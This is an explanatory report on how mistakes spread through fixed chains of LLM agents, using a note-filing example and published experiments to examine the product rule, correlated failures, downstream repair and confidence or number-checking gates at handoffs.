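# Error propagation in chains of AI agents and the use of confidence metadata to stop later steps

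## Chains of AI agents and how one wrong label spreads

An agent chain is a fixed sequence of AI agents in which each takes the previous one's output as its main input. When an early agent makes a mistake, later agents often treat it as fact and build on it, which engineers call error propagation. One proposed remedy is confidence metadata, a machine-readable confidence level that each agent attaches to its output. Later agents can use it to reject doubtful results.

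The agents in this report are programs built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, defines an LLM agent as an entity that carries out multi-step tasks on its own by combining a generative model with tools, memory and planning. The program sends the model instructions and any material the task needs. The model returns text, and the program treats some of it as commands, for instance to run a search or move a file.

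Writers differ on how much freedom the word "agent" implies. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls a system that follows a predefined path a "workflow". By that standard most agent chains are workflows, and Anthropic calls the pattern "prompt chaining". Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, like most research on error propagation, calls each step an agent even though the agents don't choose which one runs next.

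Developers split work this way because an agent with one narrow job needs a shorter prompt and can be tested separately or given a cheaper model. Anthropic describes this as trading speed for accuracy, since each call to the model becomes an easier task. Microsoft gives the example of a law firm that drafts contracts with four agents in a row: one picks a template, one adapts the clauses, one checks the draft against regulations and one assesses the risk. Fixed sequences also appeal to people who want tight control over their agents. Ma and colleagues report, from a survey of teams with agents in production, that practitioners prefer static workflows to dynamic ones, and that almost half of the applications run fewer than five steps before a person checks the work.

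Microsoft's guide also advises against using a chain when early stages might produce poor output and there is no reasonable way to stop later steps from working on it.

### A note in the wrong folder

My-Brain-Is-Full-Crew, a small hobbyist project, is an easy-to-follow example of the problem. Its ten agents manage a person's notes in Obsidian, an application that keeps notes as text files in a folder called a vault. According to the project's catalogue entry on skills.sh, *My Brain Is Full — Crew*, one agent, the Sorter, goes through the inbox every night and routes each note to a folder. OpenSkillIndex's *My-Brain-Is-Full-Crew inbox-triage* reproduces the project's instructions for this job, which are to classify the notes, move them, link them to each other and update the vault's index pages.

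An issue posted on the project's GitHub page describes how one mistake could spread through the crew. The Sorter misclassifies a project note and files it under Resources. The Connector, which links related notes, creates links based on that location. The Librarian, which checks the state of the vault, then reports healthy metrics for a structure that is wrong. The user gets no error message and might discover the mistake only weeks later, when they look for the note and can't find it.

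The issue describes this as a possibility and cites no logged incident. But the mechanism is plausible because it doesn't require the later agents to malfunction. The Connector's links may be sensible for a note in Resources. If the Librarian's metrics count broken links and stray files, the misfiled note won't be counted, because it exists and has links.

The issue uses the arithmetic of long chains to argue for a fix in which each agent tags its confidence in its output as high, medium or low. The tag goes in the note's frontmatter, a block of labelled fields at the top of the file. When a later agent receives a note tagged "low", it flags the note for the user instead of building on it. If the Sorter had been unsure and had tagged the note "low", the Connector would have left it alone and the user would have had one question to answer. The fix would not have helped if the Sorter had tagged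 the note "high", because the Connector would still have built on it.

### What crosses a handoff

Errors spread through a chain of agents at the handoff, where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), an experimental study of agents that receive wrong messages, treats the single handoff as the basic unit of every sequential pipeline.

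Handoffs between agents can take quite different forms. A research agent may pass on several pages of prose, while a classifier passes on one label. Many systems use JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields, so that the next program can pick out the folder name without interpreting a sentence. An agent may also issue a tool call, a command to other software, in which case the next agent may find only the result. The Sorter's handoff is mostly of this last kind, since its result is a file in a different place. The crew's agents also exchange messages through a shared file in the vault, according to Claude Marketplaces' *My Brain Is Full Crew*.

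Agents in a chain usually pass on their output without any account of where it came from. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of invented figures in financial analysis, describes a common chain made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent receives the text of the agent before it, with no confidence score and no access to the source documents. Builders design chains this way out of habit, though chains don't require it.

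In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied a very narrow handoff. A Planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an Executor solves the question in light of that answer, and a Critic reviews the result. In the simplest version, each step passes on only the question and a single letter, so the Executor can't tell whether the Planner was nearly certain of its "B" or close to guessing. The Executor still has the question, so it has some chance of noticing a wrong letter. Barrak counts a "repair" when a later agent corrects a wrong answer and a "harm" when it makes a right answer wrong, and the same chain can produce both.

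Barrak then replaced the bare letter with a structured handoff, in which the system validates each output and passes it on in a consistent format. The accuracy of a chain of three copies of one Claude model rose from 61% to 98% on 127 programming questions but stayed just under 80% on 283 logic questions. This uneven improvement may be due more to cleaner formatting than to better reasoning, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell. They do suggest that builders should pay attention to the form of a handoff.

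### Silent errors and crashes

The misfiled note is a silent error, a wrong output that is well formed and plausible enough that nothing fails. Errors in ordinary software are often easier to notice. For example, a program that asks for a missing file stops and prints a message showing where to look. If the Sorter had named a folder that does not exist, a one-line check would have caught the mistake, but the Resources folder exists, so the check passes.

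A chain can even turn a crash into a silent error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a case from a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. A malformed character in scraped text cut short a request to a language model, and the request failed with HTTP error 400 (bad request). A logging function wrote its error messages into the same channel from which the next step collected its material, so the messages ended up in a cache as if they were findings. The next model, prompted to look for themes across the user's notes, produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system had passed every automated test, yet it delivered this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

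Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were found because a person read the output and thought it looked odd. All the incidents come from one system, whose owner also classified them, and the collection excludes failures that weren't silent. It is therefore good evidence that the mechanism is real, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

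Ma and colleagues took a wider sample, running 12 example systems at least 20 times each. About 75% of failures were silent, meaning the run finished without any error signal. Nearly half of all failures were missing or underspecified output, which an attentive reader might well notice. Another 28% were wrong facts or entities, which are more like the misfiled note. The models were mostly small, cheap ones from 2025 or earlier, and another language model graded the answers, so the exact shares are not reliable estimates for current systems.

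OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of software security risks, also included the problem in its Top 10 for agentic applications, published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the eighth entry, "Cascading Failures", as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing impact. Most of the list is about attackers, but this kind of failure can happen without one. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, after which the defence agents downstream accept the alert and shut systems down.

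### Chains and parallel agents

Some groups of agents are not chains. In what Microsoft calls concurrent orchestration, several agents work on the same input at the same time and the system combines their results. In a debate, agents also read and criticise one another's answers. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads between agents, compares a chain with a fully connected network, using five copies of the same model. In the chain, each agent sees only the decision and justification of the agent before it, and the fifth agent's decision is final. In the network, each agent sees the responses of all four others.

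If five agents each read the troublesome note and voted on a folder, they could outvote one misreading. The Connector doesn't hold a vote because it starts from the folder the Sorter chose. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of chain as cheap to run but prone to error propagation.

Extra agents help only if they have independent evidence. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced communication faults, such as an undelivered message, into three arrangements of agents. A flat arrangement with an additional branch withstood the faults much better than a sequential one when that branch already held the evidence that later agents needed. The difference was small when the fault occurred before the evidence reached the branch. Five agents that all start from the Sorter's label would therefore be a poor safeguard if that label is wrong.

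Parallel systems have their own problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety and fairness, had four agents assess the same applications, either in sequence or independently with a judge agent combining their recommendations. The independent version removed the cascade, but with a small Llama model its approval rate was nearly 17 percentage points higher, a drift towards approving almost everything. Some tasks also have to run in order. The Connector cannot usefully link a note that has not yet been placed, so for jobs like this one the practical approach is to make the chain safer.

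### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and the gate

The fix in the GitHub issue depends on the Sorter's confidence, which is its stated estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The estimate can be a number or a word, and its usefulness depends on two separate properties.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. Suppose the Sorter files 100 notes, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated if 80 of them are in the right folder, and overconfident if only 60 are.

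Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The Sorter that puts 80% on all 100 notes and gets 80 right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the Connector cannot tell which 20 to leave alone. Suppose instead that it puts 99% on the 80 correct notes and 95% on the 20 wrong ones. Its calibration is bad, since none of the notes at 95% is right, but its discrimination is perfect, and a rule to stop at anything below 97% would catch every mistake. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

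A gate is a check at a handoff that decides whether the next step may run. Anthropic's guide includes gates in its basic picture of prompt chaining: one call writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and only then does the next call write the document. Most gates of this kind test the output itself, for example whether a required field is present. The gate in the GitHub issue tests the Sorter's tag, so it can stop a note that looks entirely normal, but only when the Sorter has doubts about it. (A record could hold more than one word, such as what the doubt is about.)

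Suppose, as an invented example, that the Sorter misfiles 20 of 100 notes and tags ten notes "low", eight of which are misfiled. The user reviews those ten, corrects the eight and finds that the other two were filed correctly. The remaining 12 misfiled notes are tagged "medium" or "high", and the Connector links them as usual.

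## How errors add up as a chain grows longer

Each agent in a chain can make mistakes, so a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. The product rule gives the simplest estimate of the total risk. If a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and every step must be right, the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of five steps at 95% each has about a 77% chance of success (0.95⁵), and a chain of ten steps at 90% each has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

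When all of a machine's parts must work, reliability engineers multiply the parts' individual reliabilities to get the reliability of the whole, a rule called Lusser's law. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the rule to AI agents and calculates that a chain of ten, each right 98% of the time, would be right only 81.7% of the time.

Writers also use the rule to explain bad results. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested three ways for a language model to turn questions about a program into queries for a code-analysis tool. The models did best when they filled in a fixed form and ordinary software built the query from it, matching the correct result in 35% to 58% of trials. They did worst when they worked through a series of tool calls, matching it in 15% to 25%. Narasimhan suggests that errors compounded, since four calls that are each 90% accurate would all succeed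 only about 66% of the time. This is plausible, but Narasimhan did not measure the accuracy of individual calls. The tool-calling version also had to put its results into a written answer, which may have lowered its score.

The product rule is exact if every step has to be right for the result to be right, the steps fail independently, and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake.

Whether every step has to be right depends on the job. In the note-taking crew, a wrong count by the Librarian does not move the note, so the user can still find it, but a wrong folder from the Sorter does more damage. A long report with one invented figure is partly right, and pⁿ does not account for partial success. The assumption that every step must be right fits best when each agent works from the previous agent's output, which is a common reason for building a chain.

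### Steps that fail together

Two steps are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Steps in a chain of agents often aren't independent, because the agents may be copies of one model with the same weaknesses, and some inputs are harder than others for every agent.

For two steps there is an exact formula, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use in a survey of how agents estimate their own reliability:

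P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all cases in which each step is right, and ρ is the correlation between the two steps, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to succeed and fail together. With p = 0.9 for both steps and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 83.7%, against 81% from the product rule. The second step is then right in 93% of cases after a correct first step, but in only 63% after a wrong one. The chain is right more often than under the product rule because the two steps more often fail in the same cases, which leaves more cases with no failure.

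The difference can be much larger in a longer chain. Suppose, for example, that five agents process 100 notes in turn, and each agent is 98% accurate on the 80 easy notes and 58% accurate on the 20 hard ones. Each agent is right 90% of the time overall, so the product rule gives 59% for the chain. The actual figure is 74%, because all five agents correctly handle about 90% of the easy notes but only about 7% of the hard ones. A builder who could identify the hard notes in advance would prevent most of the failures.

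A builder can still calculate the chance that a whole chain is right by multiplying the chance that step one is right by the chance that step two is right when step one was, and so on. In the two-step example, this is 0.9 × 0.93, which again gives 83.7%. The builder should therefore measure each agent on cases that the earlier agents got right, rather than on everything that reaches it.

Lin and colleagues measured how far off the plain product of step accuracies can be in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. A single agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. After each step, the benchmark's planning program worked out the remaining route to the goal, and the step counted as right if it didn't make this route longer. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of getting all of them right,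 but the measured figure was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the measured figure was 27.4%, about twice as high.

The correlation behind this gap was small. Over all games, the correlation between success at a step and an unbroken run of correct steps before it was 0.079. It fell to 0.035 when the researchers compared only repeated plays of the same game, which removes differences in difficulty. But it rose to 0.395 when they counted a step as correct only if it made progress. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.021 for repeated plays of the same game, too close to zero to count as an effect, and 0.265 under the stricter definition of a correct step.

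The effect of even a weak correlation grows as a chain gets longer. According to Lin and colleagues, an unbroken run of correct steps raises the accuracy of the next step by ρ·√(p(1−p))·√((1−R)/R), where R is the chance of such a run and ρ is here the correlation between the run and the next step. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the increase is one percentage point when R is 90% but about four points when R has fallen to 35%.

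ALFWorld is not strictly an agent chain, since one agent takes all the steps and sees the results of its own actions. The same researchers also tested chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. The model answered either maths problems or trivia, in one shared conversation or in separate ones. In three conditions the correlation was near zero and the product came within 1.5 points of the real success rate. Only the maths problems in a shared conversation showed a correlation, of 0.089. In that condition the model got all four answers right in 42.0% of chains, compared with 37.2% from the product. One barely significant result out of four is weak evidence. The questions also did not build on each other, so the experiment checks the formula more than it measures real chains.

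On this evidence, multiplying the steps' average accuracies is more likely to underestimate a chain's accuracy than to overestimate it. It would overestimate accuracy if errors at different steps tended to fall on different tasks, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

### Later agents that catch mistakes

The product rule also leaves out repair, which can matter far more than correlation. A simple model of repair uses the local error rate u and the acceptance probability a. The first is the chance that an agent makes a mistake of its own, and the second is the chance that a downstream agent builds on an upstream error instead of catching it.

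Let r_k be the chance that the output of step k is wrong. The agent at step k makes its own mistake with probability u. If it doesn't, its output is still wrong if its input was wrong and it accepted the error. This gives:

r_k = u + (1−u)·a·r_(k−1)

The calculation starts from r_1 = u because the first agent has no upstream errors to inherit. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version for agents that read the output of several others, and uses it to estimate risk while a system is running.

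If a = 1, every error survives, and the chance of a correct output after k steps is (1−u)ᵏ, as in the product rule. With u = 5%, the output is wrong 40% of the time after ten steps. If a is lower, the error rate levels off at u/(1−(1−u)a), which is about 9.5% for u = 5% and a = 0.5. This happens because each new agent adds mistakes at the same rate but removes some of the existing ones, and eventually the two effects balance.

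| Acceptance probability | Wrong after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

*Error rates from the formula above, with a local error rate of 5%.*

If no agent catches anything, cutting a chain from ten steps to five reduces the error rate from 40% to 23%. If agents catch half of the errors they receive, the same cut reduces it only from 9.5% to 9.3%. Once a is well below 1, builders gain more from catching errors than from shortening the chain. Better agents still help, because halving u roughly halves the error rate that a long chain approaches.

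The formula is optimistic because it treats every caught error as corrected, though the Connector might notice that a note looks out of place and be unable to move it. It also assumes that every later agent has a fresh and equally good chance to catch each error. The O'Reilly article instead assumes that a check at each handoff catches a share v of the errors from the step just before it. An agent that is right with probability p then has an effective success rate of p + (1−p)v. With p = 98% and v = 90%, a ten-step chain succeeds 98.0% of the time.

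In this version, an error that its one check misses remains, so the error rate keeps rising as the chain grows. With u = 5% and checks that catch half of all errors, a ten-step chain would be wrong 22% of the time, not 9.5%. The 90% catch rate is also an assumption. The article recommends checking that each output has the right fields and data types, but a misfiled note would pass that check.

Real chains probably fall between these two models. In the financial-analysis chain from *The Hallucination Snowball*, the chance that an error escaped rose from 24.6% to 89.3% across the handoffs, so a constant acceptance probability is hard to defend.

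Agents' acceptance of upstream errors also varies from case to case. Liu and colleagues studied systems in which agents read one another's answers. They took the cases where the upstream answer was wrong and grouped them by how strongly the downstream agent reported relying on it. The downstream agent repeated the error in 5.0% of cases in the lowest group and 97.3% in the highest, so the average for a whole system can be far from the rate in a particular group.

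### What makes repair more likely

An agent can repair more errors if it sees the original task. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields and gave every agent the original question along with all the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how poorly its claims matched a set of reference facts. In chains of three agents, the mismatch score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, whereas the product rule would suggest a rise.

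But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed or softened doubtful claims without replacing them with correct ones, and lost some true claims too. That would still be useful in a summary for a careful reader, but less so in a chain where the next agent needs a definite answer.

In the experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, agents with enough evidence to correct a wrong message still moved towards the specific wrong answer it gave. In their written reasoning, they cited the correct evidence and then adopted the other agent's conclusion.

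Repair can also come too late. In ALFWorld, the agent got back to where it had been before its first error in about 60% of the episodes that contained one, but it completed the task in only 10% of them, compared with 51% of all episodes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, because the agent spent its remaining steps undoing the damage. Harder games probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the first error may not explain the whole difference.

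If acceptance differs so much between agents, it makes sense to measure each agent separately. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran systems twice on the same question, once with an error planted in the input, and measured how much the wording and content changed at each agent. They used these changes to estimate how strongly each agent passes on different types of error, then combined the estimates along the path to the final output. In a simple chain this amounts to multiplying the estimates, so one agent that dampens errors reduces the error that reaches every agent after it.

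Across six arrangements of agents, including a sequential one, the method predicted fairly well how badly errors would spread. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, against 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. The measurements cover how much an output changes, not how often it is wrong. The researchers also used the method to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no search and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

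### Repair and harm in a three-agent chain

Barrak counted repairs in a chain of a Planner, an Executor and a Critic. Barrak assigned three models from 2024 and 2025 to these roles in eight combinations, and compared the answer at each stage with the answer key. Besides the programming and logic questions, the study used 263 questions from standardised exams.

| Model | Repairs as Executor | Harms as Executor | Repairs as Critic | Harms as Critic |
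|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

*Repair and harm rates reported by Barrak.*

In both roles, every model repaired more answers than it harmed. The repair rates look low because they appear to be shares of all exam questions, including those the previous agent got right. For example, Claude's 10.0% as Executor matches 79 repairs in 789 attempts. If each Planner erred equally often in all its chains, the Planners before Claude made roughly 160 errors in those attempts. Claude therefore fixed about half of them, so its acceptance probability was about 0.5. The same method gives an acceptance probability of about 0.9 for both GPT-4o and Gemini.

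This does not show that Claude is the best checker. About two thirds of the errors it received came from GPT-4o, the weakest Planner, which got 40% of the exam questions wrong. Gemini received errors only from Claude and other copies of Gemini, and these were probably harder to spot.

Repair had a large effect in the chain with GPT-4o as Planner, Claude as Executor and Gemini as Critic. With structured handoffs, 9% of the chain's final answers to exam questions were wrong, although the Planner had been wrong about four times as often. Under the product rule, the final error rate could never be lower than the Planner's. Gemini alone got 7.6% wrong, so the chain had no advantage over using the best model by itself.

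Barrak concludes that chains without structured handoffs fall below a competent single model. The results for chains made of three copies of one model mostly don't support this:

| Model | Exam questions | Programming questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% → 57.4% | 69.3% → 73.2% | 67.5% → 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% → 89.0% | 53.5% → 61.4% | 79.5% → 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% → 91.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 84.5% → 81.3% |

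*Accuracy of one model alone → accuracy of a simple chain of three copies, from Barrak's results.*

The product rule predicts about 20% accuracy for three steps at Claude's single-model score of 58.2%, but the chain scored 89.0%. Some of this gain is probably not real. Acting as Planner, with no help from other agents, Claude answered 87% of the same exam questions correctly. The single-model score may be too low because of the test's prompt or the method used to extract answers from the model's output.

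On the programming questions, the accuracy of the simple chains depended almost entirely on which model came last. The three chains that ended with Gemini all scored 99%. Those that ended with GPT-4o scored 72% to 73%, and those that ended with Claude scored 61% to 64%. Even a chain that began with Gemini scored only 72% if it ended with GPT-4o.

The last agent seems to have mostly answered the question afresh, which corresponds to an acceptance probability near zero. Neither the mistakes nor the correct answers of earlier agents then affect the result, so the money spent on the first two agents is wasted. A low acceptance probability is useful only if the agent still accepts correct answers. The last agent could start over because it had the full question, but the Connector can't redo the Sorter's job unless someone has given it the instructions for filing notes.

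### Where the 17.2-times figure comes from

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports much more alarming figures, with independent agents amplifying errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents.

In the study's "independent" arrangement, several agents work in parallel without reading one another's output, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the "centralized" arrangement, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results. None of the study's arrangements is a fixed sequence. Independent agents cannot build on one another's errors, so the figure is not direct evidence about a linear chain.

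Kim and colleagues say the figure measures the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, so it doesn't count wrong answers either. They estimated it from the tokens in the agents' logs. They report separately that multi-agent systems failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On average, a single agent failed at 53% of tasks and the independent agents failed at 63%. A 17-fold increase from 53% would be impossible. In their statistical analysis, the amplification figure also had no significant effect on performance after they accounted for other factors, such as efficiency.

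*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a theoretical limit. If n agents work on separate subtasks, each fails with probability p, and one failure spoils the result, then the combined failure rate is at most n times p. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so 17.2 cannot be the ratio of a combined failure rate to a single agent's failure rate. The exact failure rate for the separate subtasks is 1−(1−p)ⁿ, the same as for a chain without repair, which may be why 17.2 is easy to mistake for a fact about chains.

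Their results on PlanCraft, a planning task set in the game Minecraft, are more relevant because each move there depends on the ones before. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the multi-agent arrangements succeeded 17.0% to 34.6% of the time. The researchers mainly blame overhead. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The multi-agent team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Since every arrangement had the same token budget, these extra steps left fewer tokens for the task itself. Better checks at the handoffs would probably not have helped much, because the task did not need several agents.

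## How an error changes form and becomes harder to detect

An error in an agent chain rarely keeps its original form. Each agent summarises its input, comments on it or calculates something from it, so a wrong number near the start may reach the end as a trend or a recommendation. Anyone checking the final text then has to trace the claim back to the number before they can look it up.

The misfiled note goes through a similar change. A user who opens the note can tell from its text that it is in the wrong folder, but the Librarian's count of links doesn't show which folder the note is in.

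### From a false figure to an approved conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball*, by Singh and Pawar, illustrates the process with a financial-analysis chain. The Researcher states that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, but the true figure was $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The Writer puts both numbers into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no source documents and can check only whether the report is internally consistent, so it approves the report as sound reasoning.

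The false cost figure is easy to check because the company's annual report gives the true one. To check the growth rate, a reader needs two figures and a calculation, and can't tell from the rate alone which figure is wrong. The remark about supply chains is even harder to check because it explains a rise that may never have happened.

A calculation can also make an error more serious. If a figure is too high by a fraction e and the true growth rate is g, the calculated growth rate is (1+g)(1+e) − 1, or roughly g + e. Boeing's false cost figure of $71.2 billion is 12.8% too high. The calculated rise of 8.3% implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure, costs in the example fell by 4%, so the Writer was explaining an increase when there had been a decrease.

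Rewriting doesn't always destroy the checkable fact. The Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion, and a Reviewer with Boeing's annual report could have caught it. If the Writer had kept only the growth rate, the Reviewer would have had to find both years' figures and redo the calculation. (Any doubt the Researcher had about the figure can also get lost, but that is a separate loss.)

### Detection at each stage

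Singh and Pawar measured the effect by running the chain on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with expert answers. All four agents used GPT-4o mini. For each question, after the Researcher had finished, a program falsified two or three numbers in its output, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing error is smaller than these changes, so it is an illustration and not one of the 346.

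Two checkers then examined every agent's output. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, looked for suspicious claims. An ordinary program compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's correct values and supporting passages, and with the Researcher's original output.

| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
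| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

*Share of the 346 false numbers found in each agent's output, from *The Hallucination Snowball*.*

The largest drop comes when the Analyst turns raw figures into ratios and growth rates. The Reviewer makes little difference, probably because it edits the report without transforming the numbers.

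In the final report, 82 errors (23.7%) escaped both checkers. At least one checker caught each error at one or more of the four stages, but the two together missed about eight errors in the Researcher's output. These results don't quite support Singh and Pawar's argument that the chain itself made the 82 errors invisible, because that argument relies on every error being detectable at the start.

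A bigger problem is that the experiment counts a false number the Writer left out as undetected, just like one that is well hidden. Such deletions were probably common, since in a later run of the chain with another model and no checks, the share of false numbers still in the text fell from 96.8% in the Researcher's output to 60.7% in the final report. A deleted number isn't always harmless, because a growth rate based on it may remain. But the fall in detection combines disguised errors with deleted ones, so it doesn't measure how much damage rewriting does by itself.

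### Models as sceptics

A better model might spot more errors without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar tested this on the Researcher's output, where the false numbers are still in their raw form. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them, GPT-4o 72.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%.

The models other than GPT-4o found 71% to 98% of the false percentages, but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. A profit margin ten points too high may look odd, whereas a cost figure 20% too high can be believable for a large company. Singh and Pawar conclude that there is a limit to what any model can catch without the source.

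A plausibility check can't establish whether a plausible number is true, but the experiment doesn't show the largest share of errors that such a check can catch. It gives no false-alarm rate for the models, and a model that flagged every number would have scored 100%. Qwen may judge plausibility better, but it may also remember more public filings or flag numbers more often. The projection that Qwen would find 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report is also uncertain, because it assumes that Qwen's detection rate would fall about as fast as GPT-4o's.

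### Gates at every handoff

In the third experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with 346 false numbers. One version had no checks. Another used a number-matching program to check the finished report. The last ran the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs, where it marked false numbers and passed the next agent an instruction to use corrected figures.

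| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers surviving in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| False numbers corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

*Results of the third experiment in *The Hallucination Snowball*.*

Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is unfair to the end check. The gates could change the report, while the end check was designed only to detect errors, with no agent after it to correct them. The small difference between the first two versions is therefore presumably chance.

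A fairer test would let the end check block the report or send it back. In the first experiment, a similar program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so an end check able to block or return reports could probably stop many false ones. But the agents would then have to redo work, which an early gate would have avoided.

The loss in quality is also uncertain. The gated reports scored 0.51 points lower than those with an end check, but only 0.23 points lower than those with no check. Since the end check couldn't change anything, the 0.28-point gap between the two ungated versions suggests that scores vary by about this much by chance. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

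Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality mainly to agents failing to pass on corrections. The gates caught 266 errors, but in 87 cases the false number disappeared from the report and the correct one didn't replace it. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input.

Other agents also struggle to act on a correct warning. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports on ten agents that carried out tasks on a computer's command line and checked their own work. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time on average. But the agents repaired only 49% of the errors their checks had correctly exposed, with rates for individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%.

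### What the later gates added

The gate after the Researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, the gate after the Analyst 51.7% and the gate after the Writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar subtract each figure from 100% to get the chance that an error escapes. They treat the chain as a Markov process, in which the next change depends only on the error's current form, and multiply the three chances:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

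The gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, less than the roughly 89% the formula predicts. The gate after the Researcher missed 85 errors, and the later gates found only about five of those. The formula fails because the gates weren't independent. They all ran the same program, so if it missed a wrong number at one gate, for example because of the number's units, it was likely to miss it at later gates too.

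The escape figures also exaggerate how fast detection gets harder. They are shares of all 346 errors, although many false numbers had already gone from the text by the time it reached the later gates. Counting only the numbers that were still there gives a gentler decline:

| Gate after | Caught, of all false numbers | False numbers still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
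| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 44% |

*The last column is calculated from the results of *The Hallucination Snowball*.*

By this count, the gate after the Writer let through about 56% of the errors that reached it, compared with the 89.3% that Singh and Pawar give.

The later gates may have been useful even though they found few new errors. With gates, the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the false numbers, compared with 92.2% without gates, so at least 60% of the numbers the gate had just marked as wrong were still in the Analyst's text. The Analyst may have mentioned some of them only to reject them. After the next gate, the share fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without gates. That gate mostly caught the same numbers again, and the repeated warning seems to have had more effect.

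Singh and Pawar advise builders to spend on the first gate and say the last isn't worth its cost when money is tight. Starting with the first gate makes sense, but they didn't test a chain with only that gate, and the figures suggest it would leave many more false numbers than the full set did. Builders who replace a false value in the text, instead of attaching a warning, might not need the repetition.

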